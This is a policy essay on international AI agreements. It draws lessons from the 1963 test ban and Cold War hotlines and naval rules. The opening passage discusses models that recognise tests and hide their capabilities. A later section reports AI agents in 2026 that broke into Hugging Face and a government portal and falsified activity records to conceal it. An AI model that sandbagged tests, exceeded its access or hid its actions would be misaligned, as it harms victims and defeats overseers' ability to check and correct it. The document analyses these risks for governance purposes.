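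A model that recognises a test may hide its capabilities, and Anthropic warns that models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests. In the earlier example of two states, a clean result lowered the worried state's estimate of the danger from 20% to 5%. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught learned to hide, a clean result would lower the estimate only to about 14%. But an alarm would still raise the sceptical state's estimate from 0.5% to about 4%, well above the 1% at which a pause is worthwhile. Under a treaty, states could therefore still treat an alarm as a reason to act, but they should not accept a clean result as sufficient proof of safety. Testers may also find capabilities that a model's answers don't reveal if they can examine its internal workings, and Scholefield and colleagues want public institutes to have that access.

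Better tests are less useful for settling disputes about thresholds. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI has already met, or nearly met, conditions that people in 2020 might have set for a pause, such as behaviour that looks deceptive. Perhaps people have grown used to warning signs, or those conditions were poor measures of danger. Governments could agree in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. For example, an ambiguous result could require more safeguards and another test, and only a clear one would require a pause. Anthropic showed in 2025 that a developer can act on an ambiguous result. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI has called for international standards that define high-quality evidence, which would at least narrow the disagreement.

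Companies hold most of the evidence about their own models. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) recommends that companies disclose the security measures they have taken, who will test a model and how long the testers will have. Disclosure to a home government may not satisfy a rival state, though. Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on their own countries' models, so each would have to trust the others' results. The best solution is to make secrecy a trigger, as the 1936 naval treaty did in effect. If a developer refused access to testers that the parties had approved, the parties could treat its model as if it had crossed the threshold. Outsiders can also detect large groups of AI chips more easily than a model's capabilities.

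AI also changes faster than governments can amend a treaty. Anthropic revised its new policy four times between February and July 2026. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer limited to 10²⁴ operations could, after five years, train a model as capable as one that would need about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations today. Restrictions on research might slow this, but would be hard to enforce.

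Governments could put the duties in the treaty and let a technical body adjust the numbers, as Scholefield and colleagues propose. They would probably accept this more readily if the treaty limited each adjustment, as the tuna rule does. They could also have the computing limit fall automatically each year unless they voted to stop it. But a falling limit would eventually cover computers that ordinary people own, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor.

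## Agreements justified by harms already visible

A limit on AI development asks governments to pay for protection against a catastrophe that has not happened. They could start with harms that AI already causes, such as fraud, sexual images made without consent and break-ins by AI agents, and hope that the same rules help against something worse. The argument for this has three premises:

- Present harms are documented, so governments need not argue about whether they exist.
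- Rules against these harms have wider support than rules against extinction.
- Those rules, or the institutions that enforce them, also reduce the larger danger.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the AI Incident Database has collected more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. But some present harms are less settled than others. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a paper sceptical of existential risk, lists job losses among the "observable harms", whereas both scientific assessments left open whether AI will reduce employment overall. An agreement would need to be based on harms that governments accept AI has caused.

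Public support tends to be stronger for action on immediate harms than on existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Some of the paper's authors work for campaign organisations, but academic experiments discussed below also found more concern about immediate harms. This support may be weak, since people in the five countries the paper cites ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. The governments that a rule would restrain may also see things differently from the public.

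### Which measures serve both ends

The third premise is the weakest, because a rule can work well against a present harm and do nothing about a catastrophe.

| Measure | Present harm it addresses | Effect on the larger danger |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Break-ins, fraud and injuries | Useful if developers must also report near misses and failures in internal tests |
| Security for model weights | Theft by criminals | Keeps dangerous models from thieves, but does not help a developer control its own model |
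| Testing before release | Help with cyberattacks, harmful advice | Depends on whether testers also look for models that evade oversight |
| Bans on making sexual images of real people without consent | Abuse and humiliation | Slight, unless developers learn to build safeguards that users cannot remove |
| Labels on synthetic images | Deception | Almost none on loss of control |

Supporters of labels could reply that present harms indirectly make catastrophes more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing systems can worsen other existential risks. For example, a public that no longer trusts any image might respond badly to a pandemic. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper is presented as a first step and leaves estimates of likelihood to later research. Almost any good policy could be justified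 this way, so the argument gives negotiators little help in choosing between policies.

A measure that could reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk may not do both in the form that governments adopt. Suppose a narrow reporting rule, covering only harm to customers, costs each government 5 units and prevents 8 units of present harm. A broad rule that also covers internal tests costs 7 and prevents 8.5. A government that sees no risk of catastrophe prefers the narrow rule, because it gains 3 units from that rule and 1.5 from the broad one. Another government expects to lose 100 units to a catastrophe, and thinks the narrow rule would remove 1% of that loss and the broad rule 5%. It prefers the broad rule, because it gains 6.5 units from that rule and 4 from the narrow one.

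Both governments would accept the broad rule if the alternative were no rule. But if they justify the agreement only by present harms, neither has a reason to ask for the broad rule, and they will probably adopt the narrow one. The government worried about catastrophe has to bargain for the broad rule's extra provisions.

### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the best historical test of the argument. Nuclear weapons threatened to destroy whole countries, but the harm people could already measure was radioactive fallout from testing them.

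On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) puts the bomb's yield at 15 megatons, although its planners had expected 6. Fallout reached inhabited islands, and American authorities evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders. It also fell on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was 14 miles outside the official danger area. One crew member died that September. The Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement". President Eisenhower complained to his advisers that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks".

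Fallout also reached people who lived far from the tests. It contains strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body absorbs like calcium, so it builds up in growing bones and teeth. Scientists and volunteers in St. Louis collected baby teeth to measure it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*, the average St. Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950.

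Scientists disagreed about how such doses affected people. Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued that fallout would cause many cancers and birth defects around the world, and thousands of scientists signed his petition against testing. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, wrote in *Life* magazine that radiation from tests "need not necessarily be harmful" and "may conceivably be helpful", as History News Network recounts.

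Part of the quarrel was over whether to judge fallout by the risk to each person or by the total number of deaths. If fallout raised each person's chance of a fatal cancer by one in 100,000, nobody would notice the change in their own life, but in a world of three billion people it would cause 30,000 deaths. The rest was the scientific dispute over small doses that had divided the UN's radiation committee, and it outlasted the treaty. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) cites a 2001 government study which tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s may have killed more than 11,000 Americans, and notes that the argument over low doses continues.

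The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain first tried to ban all nuclear tests. They stopped testing in late 1958 and began negotiating, but could not agree on inspections to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. The Soviet Union offered two or three inspections a year, and Kennedy was willing to accept as few as five or six. The Soviet Union had resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States had followed. Together they tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

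The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments and made them keener on a treaty, but it did not settle the argument over inspections. In June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech, which Khrushchev praised. Khrushchev then accepted a partial ban, which he had rejected until that spring, and negotiators finished the text in Moscow by late July.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground tests as long as they do not spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It requires no inspections, and a party can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The preamble says the three original parties seek to end all test explosions, but sets no date. Physics Today's *Limited Test Ban Treaty signed* (2015) reports that the US Senate approved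 the treaty by 80 votes to 19 and that it took effect on 10 October 1963. The Nobel committee announced Pauling's Peace Prize the same day.

Concern about fallout explains the form of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty better than its timing. People had been alarmed since 1954, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed only after the Cuban missile crisis. They also had other motives. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s and wanted to put pressure on China, while the Soviet Union worried about a nuclear-armed West Germany.

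### What the test ban left out

The treaty reduced the visible harm. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that strontium-90 in baby teeth fell sharply in every country that measured it. The UN's radiation committee later estimated that the average person's annual dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts, roughly a twentieth of the natural background, and had fallen to about 0.005 by 2000. France and China refused to sign. France exploded 50 bombs in the atmosphere up to the mid-1970s, and China held its last atmospheric test in 1980.

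But the arms race continued through underground testing. By the usual counts, the United States carried out about 800 underground tests and the Soviet Union about 500 before they stopped in the early 1990s. Most of these tests came after the 1963 treaty, at a rate of around 40 a year, which was about the same as the three powers' rate of atmospheric testing between 1953 and 1958. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

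Some supporters of the 1963 partial test ban probably expected testing to continue underground. In early 1959 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, proposed banning atmospheric tests and allowing underground ones until the inspection problem was solved. Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, warned that any permitted testing could give new nuclear powers a loophole. In 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to keep testing, accepted the treaty once the White House met their conditions on further tests and monitoring. The partial ban therefore appealed both to people who cared about fallout and to people who wanted better weapons.

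The treaty may have opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. The two superpowers had shown that they could conclude an arms treaty together, and the 1968 treaty's preamble refers to the earlier treaty's promise to seek an end to all tests. However, both governments already wanted to stop nuclear weapons spreading, and China's first test in 1964 gave them a further reason, so they might have reached the 1968 treaty anyway.

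On the other reading, the treaty removed the public pressure for a full ban. Parents who had worried about strontium-90 in milk had less reason to march against underground tests in Nevada. Governments did not conclude a full ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force. But strong public pressure between 1958 and 1963 had not produced a full ban either, because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The loss of pressure probably mattered more later, when better detection methods had weakened the technical objection and fewer voters were paying attention.

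The treaty clearly passes the first of the three tests, because Pauling and Teller were still arguing when governments signed it. On restraint, it stopped a practice the parties valued but left them a more expensive substitute. Its link to the 1968 treaty is plausible but hard to prove. The treaty gives the third premise little support, because it reduced fallout without slowing the development of weapons that could destroy the countries that signed it.

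If rules cover only AI systems on sale, a company might keep its most capable model for internal use, where the public sees fewer of its failures. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly continued nuclear tests underground after agreeing to ban them in the atmosphere.

### Present harms in today's agreements

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the first binding international AI treaty. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the organisation's 46 member states drafted it with the European Union and 11 other countries, including the United States. Parties must prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, and ensure transparency and oversight, which can include identifying AI-generated content. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but it lets each government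 choose how to address risks from other companies.

The convention does less about catastrophic risk. It does not apply to national defence, and governments may exempt activities that protect national security. It also generally excludes systems still in research and development, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory could therefore lose control of a model at a stage the convention mostly does not cover.

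States have been slower to ratify the convention than to sign it. It takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη* lists the United States, Israel, Japan and Canada among the signatories. The European Parliament has voted 455 to 101 for the EU to join, but Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* notes that the EU's member governments still had to give final approval. When North Macedonia signed, it had not yet worked out what changes to national law it would need before ratifying, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

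From 2 December 2026, the European Union bans AI-made intimate imagery of people who have not consented and AI-made child sexual abuse material. Governments can support this ban without taking a view on whether AI could cause human extinction. It mainly serves to prevent this kind of abuse, but it might also force regulators to deal with models whose users can remove the safeguards, a problem that matters for preventing the use of AI to make biological weapons.

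Autonomous weapons are a harder case, because the states with the most to give up have powerful armies. Once someone activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human approval. Campaigners quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) call these weapons "no longer a hypothetical future threat". But even a present harm can be hard to document when armies hold the evidence. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that public information often does not establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

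The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, have discussed AI-based autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that the convention's expert group agreed by consensus on 4 September 2026 on elements for a possible instrument. The experts did not say whether it should be binding. In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations.

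The parties then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a few states could block the majority. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports a compromise under which government experts will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

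Some observers want willing states to negotiate elsewhere, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. That would avoid the veto, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the mine ban. Wide support for a rule against a visible harm is therefore not enough if the countries whose conduct it is meant to change don't join.

### When AI agents break into other people's systems

The intrusions of 2026 are harder to classify as present or future harm. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they falsified activity records to hide what they had done, according to VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

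Each intrusion did a familiar kind of harm to a victim who had not agreed to take part. A government can demand a report on it for the same reasons it demands one after a human break-in. But agents that act outside their permitted limits and conceal it are also part of what people who fear loss of control have been predicting. *Humanity in the Age of AI*, published in December 2025, claimed that none of the prerequisites for a catastrophe from superintelligence had materialised. That claim is harder to defend after July, although one break-in is far from humans being permanently unable to regain control.

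Governments could therefore agree on an investigation even if they disagree about what the intrusions mean. They would be less likely to agree on the remedy. A government that saw the intrusions as a security failure would require better-sealed test environments, while one that saw them as an early warning might also want limits on the next model.

States could disagree about which incidents to report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that a planned US–China incident channel would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that escaped its limits and evaded detection for a week without damaging anything might not qualify, yet it could reveal more about loss of control than a damaging accident would. Requiring reports based on an agent's behaviour as well as the damage would cover both cases. Paul Triolo,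 a technology policy specialist, suggested to VOA that an agent gaining unauthorised access could itself be a reason to notify the other country. He added that both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents.

### Whether one concern crowds out the other

People who worry about extinction sometimes object that attention to present harms uses up time and political will needed to address the larger danger. Critics of that view make the opposite complaint, as in a 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

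Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the critics' argument that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and directs companies' messages and politicians' proposals towards the future. They reply that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that academics and civil society groups have also warned of extinction. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but the reply is reasonable. More investment could also fund work on both present harms and existential risk.

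The best experimental evidence also counts against the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risks, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, ratings of the impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such fall in the larger third experiment.

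Those results come from surveys that people answered after reading a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Institutions may face a trade-off that individual readers do not, because ministry staff and summit time are limited. The *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias and privacy in 2026 to concentrate on emerging risks, while the co-chairs' summary of the UN's Global Dialogue left loss of control out of its recurring themes. Each omission might be a sensible division of labour, provided another body covers the omitted subject.

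There is less evidence on whether attention to present harms reduces concern about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi do not report whether headlines about immediate harms reduced fear of a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues instead expect campaigns about jobs and children to create demand for broader rules. They tested which messages might mobilise people, but did not follow up on what else those people would support.

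The nuclear test ban suggests that a treaty on visible harms is most likely to displace broader agreements after it succeeds, when those harms have gone. Governments worried about catastrophe should therefore try to make the first agreement require reporting of internal failures and set a date for negotiating the next step, instead of counting on a second agreement.

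## Cold War confidence-building measures

The Limited Test Ban Treaty addressed a harm that scientists could measure in children's teeth. The United States and the Soviet Union also made agreements about a harm that had not happened, a nuclear war that neither meant to start. Each saw the other as the likely aggressor, so these agreements are good evidence on whether governments can cooperate without agreeing about the source of a danger.

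### What the measures do

A confidence-building measure reduces misunderstanding between rivals but, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, does not limit the size or weaponry of their forces. Arms control limits the forces themselves. President Nixon's visit to Moscow in May 1972 produced both. He and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement that barred new silos for long-range missiles after 1 July. During the summit, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts, naval leaders signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for how captains and pilots should behave near each other.

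A government that expects its rival to attack can still gain from helping that rival avoid accidents, even if it is right about the rival's intentions. A collision or a false radar reading could start a war at a moment neither had chosen, and a nuclear war could destroy both. To cooperate on this, the two governments only have to accept that people and machines make mistakes, and that neither side wants to fight today.

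The United States and the Soviet Union took years to act on this shared interest. The official history printed with the hotline agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), traces the subject back to Soviet proposals in 1954 for safeguards against surprise attack. By mid-1962 both governments had included better communications in their plans for general disarmament, but the Soviet Union would not separate such measures from the rest of its plan. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, the United States proposed adopting them one at a time, and the two governments agreed on the hotline within months.

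| Measure | What the parties agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Keep a direct line open between the American and Soviet leaders |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | Report at once any unexplained nuclear incident that could lead to war, and any unidentified object on missile-warning systems; announce missile tests that cross the border in the other's direction |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Keep ships and aircraft at a safe distance, stop mock attacks and meet every year |
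| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Give 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops; invite foreign observers if they wish |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | Give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks; invite observers to those with at least 17,000 troops; accept inspections |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, 1987 | Staff an office in each capital around the clock to exchange notices |
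| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | Give at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch, with the launch and impact areas |

### The hotline in two wars

During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, had to use diplomatic channels that sometimes delayed their messages by many hours (Miller, 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened on 30 August 1963 and linked teleprinters by cable, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The two governments preferred writing to a telephone because a leader might speak in anger or an interpreter might make a mistake (Simon and Simon, 2017, *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*).

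According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, the first substantive message came on 5 June 1967, the day war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The two governments exchanged 20 messages in six days. Some of these served the purpose the designers had intended, as when President Johnson used the line to explain why American aircraft were flying towards the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship that Israeli forces had attacked.

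On 10 June the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, threatened military action unless Israel stopped within hours, and warned of a clash that could bring "a grave catastrophe". In response, Johnson moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment. Simon and Simon add that neither side had used it in the three weeks before the war, when there was still time to prevent it. They also think the hotline is a poor channel for negotiation, because leaders who answer each other within hours may not wait to hear what their diplomats have learned.

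The hotline was useful again, within limits, in the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. On 23 October, Brezhnev complained of Israeli ceasefire violations (*Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, 1973), and Nixon replied 34 minutes after the first copy arrived. The next night, Brezhnev sent a far more dangerous letter through the Soviet ambassador rather than the hotline. He proposed joint action and warned that he might otherwise act alone (*Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, 1973). The letter prompted the United States to raise its nuclear alert level, as the National Security Archive notes. Nixon later used the hotline to promise that he would ask Israel about letting food and blood supplies through to Egyptian soldiers east of the Suez Canal (*Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*).

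Leaders also used the hotline to apply pressure. President Carter claimed that he used it to send the toughest message of his presidency after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Communicating faster over a hotline doesn't make either leader want to reduce tensions.

### Rules for two navies

By the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships were bumping each other, and aircraft were making mock attacks on ships. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes of the American carrier *Essex*, killing everyone on board (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). The United States had already suggested talks that spring, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970.

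The U.S.–Soviet talks on incidents at sea needed only two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits this speed to naval staffs who discussed practical matters away from politics. The negotiators left out submerged submarines because the United States insisted on it. Under the agreement, surveillance ships must not endanger the ship they are watching. Crews may not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or shine lights at their bridges. The agreement sets no minimum distance and only requires ships to stay "well clear", so the navies needed a way to discuss doubtful cases.

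American and Soviet delegations met annually, beginning in 1973. According to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016), the head of the American delegation, Vice Admiral Blackie Weinel, told his officers before the first meeting not to posture or look for secrets, and to accept that the Russians might be right. That meeting produced a protocol that extended protection to merchant ships.

Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that in 1980 American officials considered postponing the review. Soviet forces had invaded Afghanistan, and the US Navy complained of repeated violations against the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review was the proper place to complain about violations, and that postponing it might let the Soviets claim a breach. The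 Americans went to Moscow but refused the lavish outings, though their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

### Notices and inspections on land

The Helsinki Final Act covered 35 states but required very little of them. Giving notice of military exercises was voluntary, and so was inviting observers. In September 1981, when the Soviet Union was pressing Poland to suppress the trade union Solidarity, it announced a very large exercise called Zapad-81 without saying how many troops would take part. The United States called this a violation but had no right to send inspectors.

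The 1986 Stockholm Document gave any participating state the right to inspect a suspicious military activity in another. Inspectors could enter the area within 36 hours of a request, and the host had to accept up to three inspections a year. This was a large change for the Soviet Union, which had long treated inspection on its territory as spying.

A simple calculation shows why inspections matter. Suppose a government thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its rival is about to attack. An attacker always masses troops first, but there is also a 2% chance of seeing troops mass for an ordinary exercise. If the government sees troops massing, the probability of an attack rises to

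0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.02) = 4.8%.

Now suppose the rival announces 95% of its exercises. Without inspections, an attacker might disguise half of its attacks as announced exercises, much as the Warsaw Pact held exercises around Czechoslovakia before invading it in 1968. Suppose the attacker could disguise only one attack in twenty if inspectors could arrive at short notice.

| What the government sees | Probability of attack if it started at 1 in 1,000 | Probability of attack if it started at 1 in 100 |
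|---|---|---|
| Troops massing, with no system of notices | 4.8% | 34% |
| An announced exercise, without inspections | 2.6% | 21% |
| An announced exercise, open to inspection | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Troops massing without notice, where inspections are in force | 49% | 91% |

A trusting government and a suspicious one both become much less worried about an exercise when it is announced, even if they disagree about how aggressive the rival is. Notices without inspections reduce worry far less. The last row shows that a system of notices also makes an unannounced exercise more alarming, so a lost or forgotten notice could be dangerous.

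The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres were meant partly to deliver notices reliably. Miller traces them to proposals for a joint crisis centre, which would have gone further than a communications line. The governments settled for linked national offices, which later handled the notices that arms control treaties required. The 1988 launch notices have lasted. When Russia suspended the New START treaty on nuclear weapons in 2023, it said it would keep sending them.

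### What each side still believed

Neither government had to think better of the other to agree to these measures. In March 1971 the head of the US Navy, Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, told a Senate committee that in a conventional war with the Soviet Navy "we would lose", according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). Shortly before he retired in 1974, he said the United States had lost control of the sea lanes to the Soviet Union. Between those two statements, the US Navy signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement and attended the first annual review.

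In November 1983, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer to rehearse the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Since 1981, Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear strike. During the exercise, Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert.

It remains unclear how frightened the Soviet leaders were. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that they did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board criticised that conclusion in a secret 1990 review, released in 2015. It found that the United States might have inadvertently put relations on a "hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles has argued from Warsaw Pact records that the scare was much smaller than the review suggests. Even on his account, neither government believed the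 other was harmless after twenty years of hotlines and notices.

The existing measures also barely applied to Able Archer. The exercise mainly involved headquarters staff, so it fell far below Helsinki's threshold of 25,000 troops and would have fallen below Stockholm's too. Negotiators had counted soldiers and tanks because an invasion of Europe would need many of them, but a rehearsal for nuclear war needed very few.

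The naval agreement worked better that autumn. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure. According to the American fleet commander quoted by Winkler, the harassment then stopped, and Soviet officers were conciliatory at the next annual meeting. The agreement dealt with specific acts by individual ships, so officers could correct problems even when relations between their governments were terrible.

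### Whether the measures prevented accidents

Incidents at sea seem to have fallen after the naval agreement. Pedrozo reports a drop from 100 to 40 a year within two years, but takes these figures from an article by a retired admiral, not from naval records. Winkler reports a substantial fall over the first decade but gives no numbers. During the 1973 war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident.

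It is harder to show that the agreement caused the fall. Relations were improving in 1972 anyway, and the US fleet shrank as the Vietnam War ended. If ships met half as often, incidents could halve without any agreement. A proper comparison would need counts of close encounters as well as incidents. New international rules against collisions at sea also took effect in 1977, although that was too late to explain the early drop.

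The results of individual complaints are better evidence. In 1983 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at an annual meeting, "those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets objected. Lehman had no obvious reason to flatter the Soviet Navy, which he was using to justify a much larger American fleet.

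The agreement was less effective when the dispute was about legal rights. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea. The Americans were sailing through waters claimed by the Soviet Union to assert a right of passage that the Soviet government denied. The crews knew what they were doing, so clearer signals would not have helped. The governments had to settle the legal question, which they did in 1989 by agreeing on a common interpretation.

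Governments generally gave the notices that the Stockholm Document required. American officers carried out the first inspection near Minsk in August 1987, and Soviet officers were inspecting NATO exercises within months. But compliance does not show that the rules prevented a war. Mikhail Gorbachev was already improving relations with the West, which encouraged the Soviet Union to comply and also made an attack less likely. A review of Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea* says the 1972 agreement contributed considerably to keeping the Cold War cold. That may be true, but nobody can know how many wars accidents would have started without the agreement.

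### Channels that failed

In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not been passed on to the radar crews. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin before the operators concluded that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

To address this kind of problem, Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed in June 2000 to set up a joint early-warning centre in Moscow, where officers from both countries would share data on missile launches. The two militaries had shown that this could work over the previous new year, when Russian officers sat beside Americans in Colorado in case computer date errors produced false warnings. But the Moscow centre never opened. The governments argued about taxes and legal liability, then fell out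 over missile defence and many other issues. Both continued to say they supported the idea.

The United States and China had more trouble even reaching each other in a crisis. They agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on safety at sea, and separately set up a presidential hotline. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, but they did not take his calls. *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (Griffiths, 2010) finds that the agreement on maritime talks appears to have contributed nothing to preventing or resolving the incident. The special meeting that the agreement provided for took place that September.

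The American and Chinese defence ministries had been connected by a dedicated telephone link for about 15 years when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The Pentagon requested a call between the defence ministers, but China refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere. China had already suspended several military dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two presidents agreed to restore military contacts.

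More written agreements between the United States and China would probably not have helped. The U.S. Naval Institute pointed out in December 2023 that the two countries' existing understandings already contained the mechanisms that worked with Russia. China seems to treat contact as something the United States has to earn by behaving well, while the United States wants contact most when relations are bad. Chinese officers may also lack the authority to answer until their political leaders have decided on a position. Both possibilities would affect the incident line on AI risk that US officials announced plans for in September 2026 (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

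Notices also failed in a different way before Russia invaded Ukraine. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document, which had replaced the Stockholm Document, to ask Russia why it had troops near the border. Russia did not answer. Its silence was useful as a warning, as the last row of the table would suggest, but the request did not stop the invasion because Russia had already chosen war.

### Why the naval agreement lasted

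American and Soviet sailors faced similar risks, because both navies operated around the world and either could lose a ship or crew in a collision. The risk is less evenly shared off China, where American ships and aircraft regularly collect intelligence near the coast. China has done much less of this near the American coast, and it has less reason to make the American missions safer if fear of a collision might keep them away. American officials have said that China sees safety rules as giving a seat belt to a speeding driver.

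The agreement also left the work to people who knew ships and whose careers gained from the arrangement. Winkler quotes an American delegate who thought the Soviet Navy valued dealing directly with the US Navy because this set it apart from the other Soviet services. A similar navy-to-navy agreement with China might miss many of the people involved. Pedrozo found that ships and aircraft from civilian agencies were responsible for most Chinese interference with American vessels between 2005 and 2009. He also argued in 2012 that the Chinese navy was too weak to deserve the recognition such an agreement would give it. China has since built the world's largest navy by number of ships, so that objection is out of date.

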